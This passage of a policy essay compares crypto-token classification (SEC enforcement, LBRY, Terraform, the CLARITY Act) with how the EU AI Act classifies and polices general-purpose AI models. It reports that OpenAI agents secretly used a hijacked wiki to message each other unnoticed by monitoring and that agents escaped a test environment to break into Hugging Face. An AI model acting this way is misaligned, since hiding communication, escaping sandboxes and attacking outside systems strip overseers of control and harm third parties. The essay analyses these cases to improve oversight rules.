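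The lag between closed and open-weight models limits what labelling one model can achieve. When tests find a dangerous ability in a closed model, a regulator can expect an open-weight model to have it within roughly half a year. The regulator should use that time to warn defenders and to ask open-weight developers to test for the ability before releasing their models.

### The AI Act's duties after release

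The AI Act accounts for some of these changes. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, GLM-5.3 would count as a later stage of GLM-5.2, so Z.ai couldn't present it as a new product with a clean record. Providers must keep their documentation up to date throughout a model's life, and providers of models with systemic risk must also keep assessing and reducing those risks.

These duties differ sharply depending on which class the model is already in:

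| What happens after release | Model with systemic risk | Other general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trains it further | Update the documentation and reassess the risks | Update the documentation, and notify the Commission if the total passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A stranger publishes a much better harness | Take it into account in the continuing risk assessment | No duty to test or reassess |
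| Someone uses it to cause serious harm | Report the incident | No duty to report under Article 55 |

The last column shows the main weakness, and the hypothetical model with 9×10²⁴ FLOP belongs in it. If users discovered after release that the model was unusually good at hacking, the Act would not require its provider to find out or to tell anyone.

Even for models in the stricter class, incident reports don't cover a new ability that hasn't yet led to harm or a breach. The Commission counts as incidents deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model itself, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of its provider's control.

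Signatories to the Commission's code of practice for model providers must track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. The reporting deadline is five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

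OpenAI's first known incident report shows how hard the reporting deadlines are to apply. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there over about two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission has since received a report but won't say when it arrived. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage, so it isn't clear which deadline, if any, applied. Every deadline also depends on the provider noticing the incident, and OpenAI's monitoring had missed this one.

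The EU AI Act's panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level, and companies that build on a model can complain if they think its provider is breaking the rules. After an alert, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk, even years after its release.

Under the guidelines, a designated provider's new duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. A provider that crossed the compute threshold without notifying the Commission has the duties from the day it crossed and can face a fine. Starting a designated provider's duties at the decision is fairer than the treatment of Ripple, whose old sales a court found illegal years later, because a provider can't reasonably comply with duties triggered by an ability that outsiders have only just discovered. But a provider below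 the threshold then gains nothing by looking for new abilities, since it has no extra duties until someone else finds them.

A modest rule could fix much of this by requiring providers of general-purpose models close to the threshold to repeat a short set of dangerous-capability tests every six months, using the best public harness and a larger budget, and to send the Commission the results. This would cost a large developer very little. For small developers, AISI or Commission staff could run the tests, at least on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

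### The one-third rule for downstream modifiers

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and so responsible for it, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

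The hypothetical company used 9×10²⁴ FLOP to develop its model, including 3×10²⁴ on synthetic data. Suppose it publishes the weights, and a second company trains the model further with 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

1. **Does the second company become a provider?** For a model outside the stricter class, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updated the parameters, which leaves out the synthetic data. The base is therefore 6×10²⁴ and a third of it is 2×10²⁴. Even a third of the full 9×10²⁴ would be only 3×10²⁴. The second company used more than either, so it becomes the provider of the modified model.
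2. **Which class is the modified model in?** To decide this, the guidelines use the cumulative total, including the compute behind any weights that the developer reused. The total is 9×10²⁴ + 3.5×10²⁴ = 1.25×10²⁵ FLOP. This is above 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that the modified model has systemic risk.

The second company must notify the Commission and comply with the stricter duties, though it can contest the presumption. The first company remains the provider of the original model, which stays in the ordinary class. The second company's documentation, copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the modification. Its risk assessment can't sensibly be limited to the modification, because most of the model's abilities come from the original training. The first company had no duty to do adversarial testing, so the second may have no earlier test results to build on.

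A company that modifies a model might not know that the result has crossed into the systemic-risk class. The Act doesn't require providers to tell companies building on their models how much compute was used in training. For the one-third test, the guidelines include a substitute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The guidelines include no substitute for the cumulative total, so a modifier without the original figure may wrongly conclude that its model is in the ordinary class.

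Smaller modifications produce an odder result:

| Compute added by the modifier | More than a third of 6×10²⁴? | Cumulative total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²³ | No | 9.5×10²⁴ | The modifier isn't a provider, and the model is below the threshold |
| 1.5×10²⁴ | No | 1.05×10²⁵ | The model is above the threshold, but the modifier isn't a provider |
| 3.5×10²⁴ | Yes | 1.25×10²⁵ | The modifier is the provider of a model with systemic risk |

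In the middle row, apparently nobody has to notify the Commission, because the original company's model is still at 9×10²⁴ and the modifier doesn't have a provider's duties. The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only indicative and that any change that takes a model over the threshold is significant, but it would be better to write that into the guidelines.

The rule also lets a modifier of a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP use up to a third of that compute, 10²⁵ FLOP, without becoming a provider. That is enough compute to put a new model in the stricter class. Several companies could each do this in turn.

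The Commission uses a proportion because retraining a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the threshold as "quite high", and the Commission expects few modifications to reach it for now. This spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for customer service or legal research. But the compute used in a modification is a poor guide to its effect on dangerous abilities. Wei and colleagues' attacker used at most about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the guidelines. The researchers who undid Llama 2's safety training would also have been far below it.

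The guidelines imply that the original provider is responsible for small modifications. They hold whoever makes a large modification responsible for it, on the ground that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how the risk would change. A provider can easily foresee eight hours of retraining, so it should include cheap modifications in its risk assessment before it publishes any weights. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 took a similar approach by treating models fine-tuned with limited compute as derivatives of the original. In the EU, however, this works only if the original model is already in the stricter class.

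### Harm before release

All these duties assume that the provider has put the model on the market or intends to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. OpenAI's monitoring didn't detect the agents' behaviour, and an unrelated outage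 brought it to light about two months later. The public knows what happened only because the two companies chose to describe it.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so the agents' accidental escape into the real world doesn't count. The Act's exception for internal use is also limited. It would probably cover an evaluation that serves no customer, but it might not cover a lab that uses the same model to write code for its commercial products.

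The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle offers a better argument. If an internal model came from the same main training run as one already on the market, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the provider's duties would cover both. It isn't public whether that was true in the Hugging Face case. Making the duty to report a break-in depend on the model's training run would also be arbitrary.

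A trigger tied to market release comes too late for harm a model causes before then. Developers may keep a model for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about half a year, and during that time they run the tests most likely to reveal or provoke dangerous behaviour. A model that attacks other people's computers does harm whether or not anyone has bought access. Securities law doesn't have this problem, because a token that Telegram had designed but not yet offered couldn't have misled a buyer. It therefore made sense for the duties to begin with the offer.

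The Act already provides a starting point by requiring a provider to notify the Commission when it plans a training run that will pass the threshold. The duties to protect the model and report serious incidents could begin then too, while documentation for customers could wait until release. California has moved partly in this direction with SB 53, which covers developers that have started training a frontier model and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

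Developers could object that early reporting would discourage hard tests, because only tests that provoke bad behaviour lead to reports. The duty should therefore apply only when a model's actions reach someone else's systems, or when the developer loses control of the model or its weights. Developers would not have to report a failed escape inside a sealed test. Another objection is that the Commission has little authority over a model that a US company never offers in Europe. It could still require reports from companies that sell other models in the EU, which include most of the leading developers.

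### Which way the label moves

Rule 400 and the CLARITY Act drafts mostly detail how a token's issuer can show that the reason for strict regulation no longer applies. A token rarely moves into the strict class unless its issuer acts, because the SEC doesn't count promises by people unconnected to the issuer. But a model's assessed hazard can rise without any action by its provider, because someone else publishes a better harness or chips become cheaper, and the provider can't certify that this won't happen.

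MiCA is an exception among token rules because a stablecoin can become "significant" as more people hold and trade it, and its issuer then has stricter duties. This approach suits models better, since the authorities watch for growth instead of waiting for the issuer to make a new promise. But an issuer can count its holders and transactions each quarter, while the provider of an open-weight model may not know who is using it or how.

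A model can also become less dangerous without any action by its provider. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks worked only between the time Firefox's developers published the fixes and the time they sent them to users. If the developers shortened that interval to a few hours, the same model would be much less useful to an attacker. Defenders can also use strong models to find and repair flaws before criminals get comparable models.

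A model that was once dangerous may not stay dangerous, because how much it adds to an attacker's options depends on the defences at the time and on what else the attacker could use. Defences improve unevenly, however. Browsers update automatically, but a hospital may run the same equipment for 15 years, and better software does not protect people from a pathogen.

The AI Act's relative standard does not account for defences. Newer models gain more than older ones from extra computing, so an old model could become considerably more dangerous after release while falling further behind the leading models, which would make it easier to remove from the class. A model should leave the class when tests against current defences show that it no longer adds much to what an attacker could do, whether or not better models exist. For open-weight models, the regulator would have to run those tests with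 the best harness outsiders have built, since attackers would use it.

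## Who decides the class, and what mistakes cost

US token regulation shows how much the outcome depends on who runs those tests and acts on the results. The SEC reversed its view of Solana and several other tokens without any change in the statute.

There are four main ways to decide a product's class:

| Way of deciding | Who decides | When the company learns its class | What can change the answer |
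|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | An agency sues and a judge rules | Often years after the sale | An appeal, or an agency that drops the case |
| Interpretation | An agency publishes its reading of the law | In advance, if its product resembles the examples | New leaders at the agency, or a judge who disagrees |
| Statute | The legislature | In advance, if the wording is clear | Another statute |
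| Self-classification | The company, subject to challenge | At once, but provisionally | A successful challenge |

Most regimes combine several ways of deciding a product's class. MiCA and the AI Act set out classes in statute, and companies classify their own products first. For tokens, the US relied mainly on enforcement until 2025 and has relied mainly on interpretation since then.

### Enforcement from 2017 to 2024

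According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, the SEC brought 207 crypto enforcement actions between July 2013 and the end of 2024. All but seven came after Jay Clayton became chair in May 2017. The SEC brought 70 under Clayton and 125 under Gary Gensler, who took over in April 2021. The annual count peaked at 47 in 2023.

About two-thirds of the actions under Gensler alleged fraud, as did just over half of those under Clayton, so most weren't purely disputes about classification. But 74 of the 195 alleged no fraud, and many of those were about whether a company should have registered. The fraud cases also depended on classification, because the SEC can pursue fraud only where there is a security.

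The commissioners often disagreed about these cases. Where their votes are public, they approved half of the Clayton-era actions unanimously, but only 37% of the Gensler-era ones. Two of the dissenters, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, were still commissioners when the Republicans took control of the agency in January 2025. A company that read their dissents could have guessed that its legal position would change under a new president.

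Enforcement can also go wrong in individual cases. In 2023 the SEC persuaded Judge Robert Shelby in Utah to freeze the assets of the crypto company DEBT Box. He later found that the SEC's lawyers had misled him, and in 2024 he dismissed the case and ordered the agency to pay about $1.8 million in fees and costs.

### The argument over notice

Critics call this approach "regulation by enforcement" and say the SEC punished companies for breaking rules it had refused to write. Peirce described the effect on the industry in 2024: "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried." A proposal for a model state law, published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, criticizes the SEC's most concrete guidance for listing many factors without saying how to weigh them. It adds that settlements are a poor way to resolve new legal questions, because each side has its own reasons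 for settling.

Defenders answer that the law was known and that companies simply disliked it. Gurbir Grewal, who ran the SEC's enforcement division, said in 2024 that courts had rejected the industry's arguments for a decade. Reiners makes the same point with a list of rulings. In 2018, for example, Maksim Zaslavskiy, who had sold tokens supposedly backed by real estate and diamonds, argued that securities law was too vague to apply to him. Judge Raymond Dearie let the prosecution go ahead.

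Defenders also argue that a precise rule would be easier to evade. If the SEC had published a list of safe token designs in 2018, promoters would have copied the features on the list and kept raising money from the public.

Each side is right about different transactions. After the SEC's report on The DAO in July 2017, a company that sold an unfinished token by promising to raise its value had fair warning. Exchanges had much less warning, because judges disagreed about resales.

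The SEC could have given more notice without adopting a rigid rule. Its staff can tell a company in a "no-action letter" that they won't recommend enforcement if it sells its token as described. They sent only a few of these letters to token companies, including one in 2020 for VCOIN, a currency in the online game IMVU. The SEC now lists VCOIN as an example of a collectible. No-action letters let staff review the facts of one product before it is sold, and a promoter can't easily exploit a letter because it covers only the facts the promoter disclosed.

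In July 2022, Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for tokens. The agency refused in a single paragraph in December 2023, and Coinbase challenged the refusal in court. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025), the SEC said it disagreed that existing law was unworkable for tokens, was busy with other rules, and preferred to proceed step by step.

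On 13 January 2025 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, found this explanation inadequate. The SEC lost even though courts are especially reluctant to second-guess an agency that declines to make rules, as Kramer Levin's *Third Circuit Chides SEC for Terse Refusal to Engage in Crypto Rulemaking* notes. But the court didn't order the SEC to write rules. According to Jones Day's *Unanimous Third Circuit SEC Must Justify Crypto Rulemaking Refusal* (2025), it told the agency only to reconsider and explain itself better. Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) adds that the judges agreed with the SEC on many points of substance.

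Gibson Dunn, which represented Coinbase, stresses a separate opinion by Judge Stephanos Bibas, who criticised the SEC on due-process grounds for giving too little guidance. The ruling itself supports a narrower complaint than the industry's. An agency may choose enforcement over rules, but it has to give reasons that a court can examine.

### The SEC reverses itself

The SEC didn't defend its old policy again. Donald Trump became president a week after the ruling, and Uyeda, the new acting chair, set up a task force to rethink crypto regulation. The agency dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*, the agency dismissed seven crypto cases under the next chair, Paul Atkins. It started 13 crypto actions in 2025, down from 33 the year before, and all eight of those started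 under Atkins alleged fraud.

Reiners objected that the SEC was dropping cases before its task force had decided anything. He worried most about "policy lock-in", where markets adjust so quickly that a later SEC can't change course without hurting people. One day after the SEC dropped the Coinbase case, in which it had called Solana's token a security, the exchange operator CME Group announced futures contracts on that token. In 2026 the SEC chose 16 of its 18 examples of digital commodities because they already had futures contracts. The SEC says a token doesn't need futures to qualify, but its choice shows how a market that grew up after a dropped lawsuit can make the new policy look settled.

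He also pointed to an appearance of favouritism. The SEC paused its fraud case against Justin Sun, the entrepreneur who had taken control of Steem, after Sun had invested $30 million in a crypto venture backed by the Trump family. This doesn't prove that the investment influenced the agency, but an agency that can drop any case without a ruling on the facts will find such suspicions hard to answer. John Reed Stark, who once ran the SEC's internet enforcement office, went further in *Demolition by Design* (Stark, 2026). He told senators in July that the agency had abandoned its duty to protect investors.

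The March 2026 interpretation came three years and eight months after Coinbase's petition. The SEC first held round tables and received more than 300 written submissions, but it didn't go through the notice-and-comment procedure that binding rules normally require. It could skip that step because the document only interprets existing law. Still, Atkins's SEC has told companies much more about its views than Gensler's did.

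The SEC and CFTC say they will follow the interpretation in their own work, including enforcement, but it doesn't replace the Howey test. Judges owe it less deference than they once might have, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what unclear statutes mean.

A future SEC could therefore withdraw the interpretation and sue over similar conduct. Issuers that had relied on it could try a defence under Section 19 of the Securities Act, which protects people who follow an SEC rule in good faith even if the agency later rescinds it. A court would first have to accept that an interpretation counts as a rule for this purpose. Opponents have already asked for changes, with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen complaining in April 2026 that the interpretation gave broad groups of tokens sweeping exemptions (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

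### What happened to LBRY

LBRY, a small company in New Hampshire, built a network where people could publish and find videos without relying on a single host. The network opened in 2016 with its own token, LBC, which users spent to publish files and tip creators. The company never held a big launch sale. It set aside 400 million of a planned billion tokens and sold some over the following years to pay its staff and develop the network.

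The SEC sued LBRY in March 2021. It said the company had received more than $11 million in cash, Bitcoin and services for unregistered securities, but didn't accuse it of fraud. LBRY answered that many people bought LBC to use it, and that the company had no fair notice because the SEC had previously concentrated on companies that raised money through launch sales.

Judge Paul Barbadoro ruled against LBRY in November 2022 without a trial. He accepted that some buyers wanted to use the token, but held that the company had still sold it as an investment. LBRY had told people that the token's long-term value depended on its team's work, and its large holding meant that it would gain from a higher price, as the buyers would. He rejected LBRY's defence that it lacked fair notice, because the SEC was applying a Supreme Court test that hundreds of courts had already used.

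The SEC first asked for about $22 million, then reduced its request to $111,614 because of LBRY's finances. In July 2023 the judge imposed the smaller sum and barred further violations. He took no position on whether other people's resales of LBC needed registration. That October LBRY announced it was closing and blamed debts to its lawyers, the SEC and a private lender. The litigation probably did far more damage than the penalty, which was about 1% of what LBRY had raised.

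The SEC's decision in March 2026 to list LBC as a digital commodity doesn't contradict the ruling, because Barbadoro classified LBRY's sales between 2016 and 2022, and the SEC classified the token as it stood in 2026. Some tension remains, though. LBC already worked on a running network when the SEC sued, so the token itself would probably have met the 2026 definition then too. Barbadoro also relied partly on LBRY's own holding of LBC, which he thought any reasonable buyer would notice, whereas under the new interpretation the SEC looks mainly for explicit and fairly detailed promises. If the SEC had applied that interpretation in 2021, it might still have sued over LBRY's public statements, but its case would have been weaker. LBRY's founders can reasonably feel that the agency changed its mind after the old view had already harmed their company.

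### What the label did to token prices

Token holders can lose money when the SEC calls their token a security, even if they have done nothing wrong. Researchers usually measure this with an event study, in which they estimate how the token's price would have moved with the rest of the market and compare that with how it moved around the announcement.

Aman Saggu, Lennart Ante and Kaja Kopiec studied tokens that the SEC had named as securities in its enforcement actions. In the week after the announcement, the tokens fell by about 12% relative to a model's prediction, and they hadn't recovered a month later. Trading volume rose before some announcements, which suggests that some people had advance information.

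Raphael Auer and Stijn Claessens of the Bank for International Settlements studied how crypto markets reacted to 151 regulatory news items from 2015 to mid-2018. News about bans or about treating tokens as securities caused the largest falls. News about laws written specifically for tokens coincided with strong gains. General warnings to investors had no measurable effect.

Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach compared regulatory announcements in many countries with trading on crypto exchanges to see whether traders moved into or out of the affected country. They found no systematic effect from either new licensing regimes or enforcement actions.

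These results are reasonably consistent, since an announcement about one token can lower its price while traders in the same country keep trading other tokens. The price studies also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of exchanges' responses to it. In June 2023, days after the SEC named Solana and Cardano in its cases against Binance and Coinbase, the trading app Robinhood said it would stop supporting both tokens. The SEC now lists both as digital commodities.

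The most dramatic example is XRP, which lost more than 30% of its value when the SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, according to the Federalist Society's proposal. This is one token with no comparison group, but Bitcoin was rising at the time, so a general fall in the market doesn't explain the drop. Coinbase suspended XRP trading the next month and resumed it in July 2023, after Judge Torres's ruling, but anyone who had sold at the bottom missed the recovery.

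A lower token price isn't in itself a cost to society, because the buyer gains what the seller loses. The drop may also correct a price that was too high because the issuer had disclosed too little. But an agency that labels a token a security and later withdraws the label has moved money from sellers to buyers for no good reason.

### Congress fails to settle it

Atkins told senators in February 2026 that a later administration could undo any clarity that came only from the SEC (Dalal, 2026, *'A Big, Bipartisan Group Working Hard' On Crypto Bill*). He said a statute would end the "whiplash" of regulation by enforcement (Chief Investment Officer, *SEC’s Atkins Backs Digital Clarity Act at Senate Banking Hearing*).

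The CLARITY Act was supposed to be that statute. On 15 September the Senate voted 49–50 on ending debate over whether to take up the bill. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reports that every Democrat who voted was opposed, along with four Republicans and the two independents. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so supporters were 11 short, and the bill itself did not come to a vote.

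Opponents of the bill thought its rules were too lenient and disliked giving most of the oversight to the CFTC, a much smaller agency than the SEC, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Supporters pointed out that without the bill, the rules would change with each president. Both concerns are reasonable, and the vote leaves the second unresolved. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless the Senate revives it first.

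On 24 November Warren, Van Hollen and Senator Tina Smith asked Atkins to withdraw the SEC's own proposal for token sales (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). In another letter, they and Senator Jack Reed asked the SEC to repeal a five-year exemption it had introduced in September for platforms trading tokenised shares. The senators said the exemption would create a "shadow stock market" (*Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026).

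These letters matter more than most because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Warren, Van Hollen Urge SEC to Withdraw ‘Reg Crypto,’ Repeal Tokenized-Stock Exemption* (2026) predicts that Warren will lead the Senate Banking Committee from January and reports that an SEC advisory committee planned to discuss the share-trading exemption on 3 December. The SEC hasn't announced that it will withdraw either measure.

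Congress can overturn a new agency rule by resolution, but Trump would almost certainly veto the resolution. So the SEC can probably adopt its rules, and token companies will have to decide how much to rely on them before the next presidential election.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The EU has settled by statute who decides the class of a general-purpose AI model. Providers classify their own models by training compute, and the Commission can overrule them. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the rules, through the following steps:

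1. **Ask for information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. It may do so when the documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through the provider's ordinary interface or by other means, including the source code.
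3. **Request changes.** Under Article 93, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine the provider.** Article 101 allows fines for breaking the rules, giving false information, refusing access or ignoring a request for changes. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings first and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

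Fines are capped at the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue so far could pay at most €15 million, which may be less than it spends on a few days of computing. The power to restrict the model matters more than the fine for such a company.

The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine, a restriction or a recall by early December. Four months is a short time, and the steps before a fine can happen in private. OpenAI's incident report on the hijacked wiki shows that the Commission is receiving information, but outsiders can't see what it does with it. The SEC's cases were slow and sometimes unfair, but they produced public opinions that other companies could study. The Commission should publish short summaries of how it resolves classification disputes, even when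 it fines nobody, so that outsiders don't have to guess what was settled in private.

The Act also has no approval stage, so a provider that has notified the Commission can release its model without waiting for an answer. In practice, the Commission will usually decide after release.

### Promises and bills in the US

The US has no federal law that classifies frontier AI models. President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The task force is due to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

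The next administration can abandon these commitments, just as it can abandon the SEC's interpretation. But the commitments are weaker, because courts will enforce the law that the interpretation explains, while a company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor may face no legal penalty.

Members of Congress have put forward three main alternatives, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ in what happens before release:

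- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to outsiders, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

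The MONITOR Act is the clearest of the three about who decides and when, but a single approval at release would miss abilities that appear later. Evaluators inside a company could see a model during development and keep testing it after release. But they could come to depend on the company's staff for access and explanations, so they would need the right to publish their disagreements, or at least to take them to the regulator.

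### What mistakes cost

Terraform shows how much money can be lost when a decision about a token comes late. When its dollar-tracking coin failed in May 2022, the linked tokens lost about $40 billion in market value within days. The SEC sued nine months later, and in April 2024 a jury found the company and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud.

They settled that June for $4.55 billion, the largest sum in any crypto enforcement action. But Terraform was already bankrupt, and the SEC agreed to be paid only after the victims and other creditors. The bankruptcy plan estimated that those creditors would share between about $185 million and $442 million, or roughly 1% of the lost market value at best. Market value overstates what holders had paid, since many bought before the price rose, but most of the money was still gone. Judge Engelmayer sentenced Kwon to 15 years in prison in December 2025.

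Telegram's buyers did much better. The company agreed to return more than 70% of their money after Judge Castel blocked delivery of the Grams. This was partly because Telegram was a working company with money left, but timing also helped. Because the ruling came before the tokens were released, the loss was limited to 175 wealthy buyers.

So early decisions are useful for tokens too, and the argument for them is stronger for models. The costs of the two possible errors depend on whether the provider keeps control of the product:

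| Product | If the label is too strict | If the label is too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The price falls, exchanges drop it and the company may close; exchanges can relist the token later | Buyers lose money and recover some of it if the issuer is solvent |
| Hosted model | Release is delayed, and can go ahead once the regulator corrects the mistake | The provider can cut off access, but earlier harm remains |
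| Model with downloadable weights | Release is delayed, and researchers and small firms wait for it | Nobody can recall the copies |

A simple calculation shows when a review before release is worth its cost. Suppose that a share p of products is dangerous, and that each dangerous one causes harm H if nobody stops it. A review catches a share d of the dangerous ones. If the regulator waits until after release, it can still recover a share r of the harm. The review is then worthwhile when

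p × d × (1 − r) × H > D

where D is what the review costs per product, including the delay.

Suppose one in ten token sales is fraudulent, each fraud costs buyers $20 million, review before the sale catches half of the frauds, and a later court could recover half of the money. Review then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $500,000, in unrecoverable losses per sale. A full review of each small sale could easily cost more than that, so the SEC may be right to let small issuers sell first and face a challenge afterwards.

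Suppose the same review is applied to open-weight models, one in a hundred of which would enable $10 billion of harm. Nothing is recoverable, so r is zero and the result is $50 million per model. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true p or H. But a few weeks of testing by a government team would cost far less than $50 million, and the team could work while the developer runs its own tests. The delay could cost a leading developer more, but its rivals would gain part of what it lost, so the overall loss would be smaller.

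The formula also explains why a hosted model can go through a lighter review than one with downloadable weights. A provider can widen access to a hosted model in stages, and reclassifying it later can still limit the harm. Publishing the weights ends that option, so a regulator should require its own tests before a provider publishes the weights of a model that may have dangerous abilities, even if the model has been available online for months.

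Lawsuits filed after a model's release would be far too slow a way to decide its class. The SEC's case against Ripple took four years and eight months, and at the recent pace of AI development, open-weight models would gain a disputed ability long before a case of that length ended.

When models must be reviewed before release, a cautious official may hold back a harmless one because people blame regulators more for disasters than for delays. These delays hurt small developers most. A deadline would help, and for most models it is reasonable to let the developer go ahead once it passes unless the regulator has published a reason to refuse. But if the regulator's own tests have already flagged a model's weights as dangerous, the developer should need explicit approval.

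A new administration can also correct an overly strict classification more easily than an overly lenient one. It can let a developer release a restricted model the next day, but it can do very little about a model whose weights are already public. A statute could allow for this by letting the regulator tighten a model's classification immediately, subject to appeal, but loosen it only after publishing test results and waiting a month for objections. The SEC had no such restriction in 2025 and could drop a case in a day.
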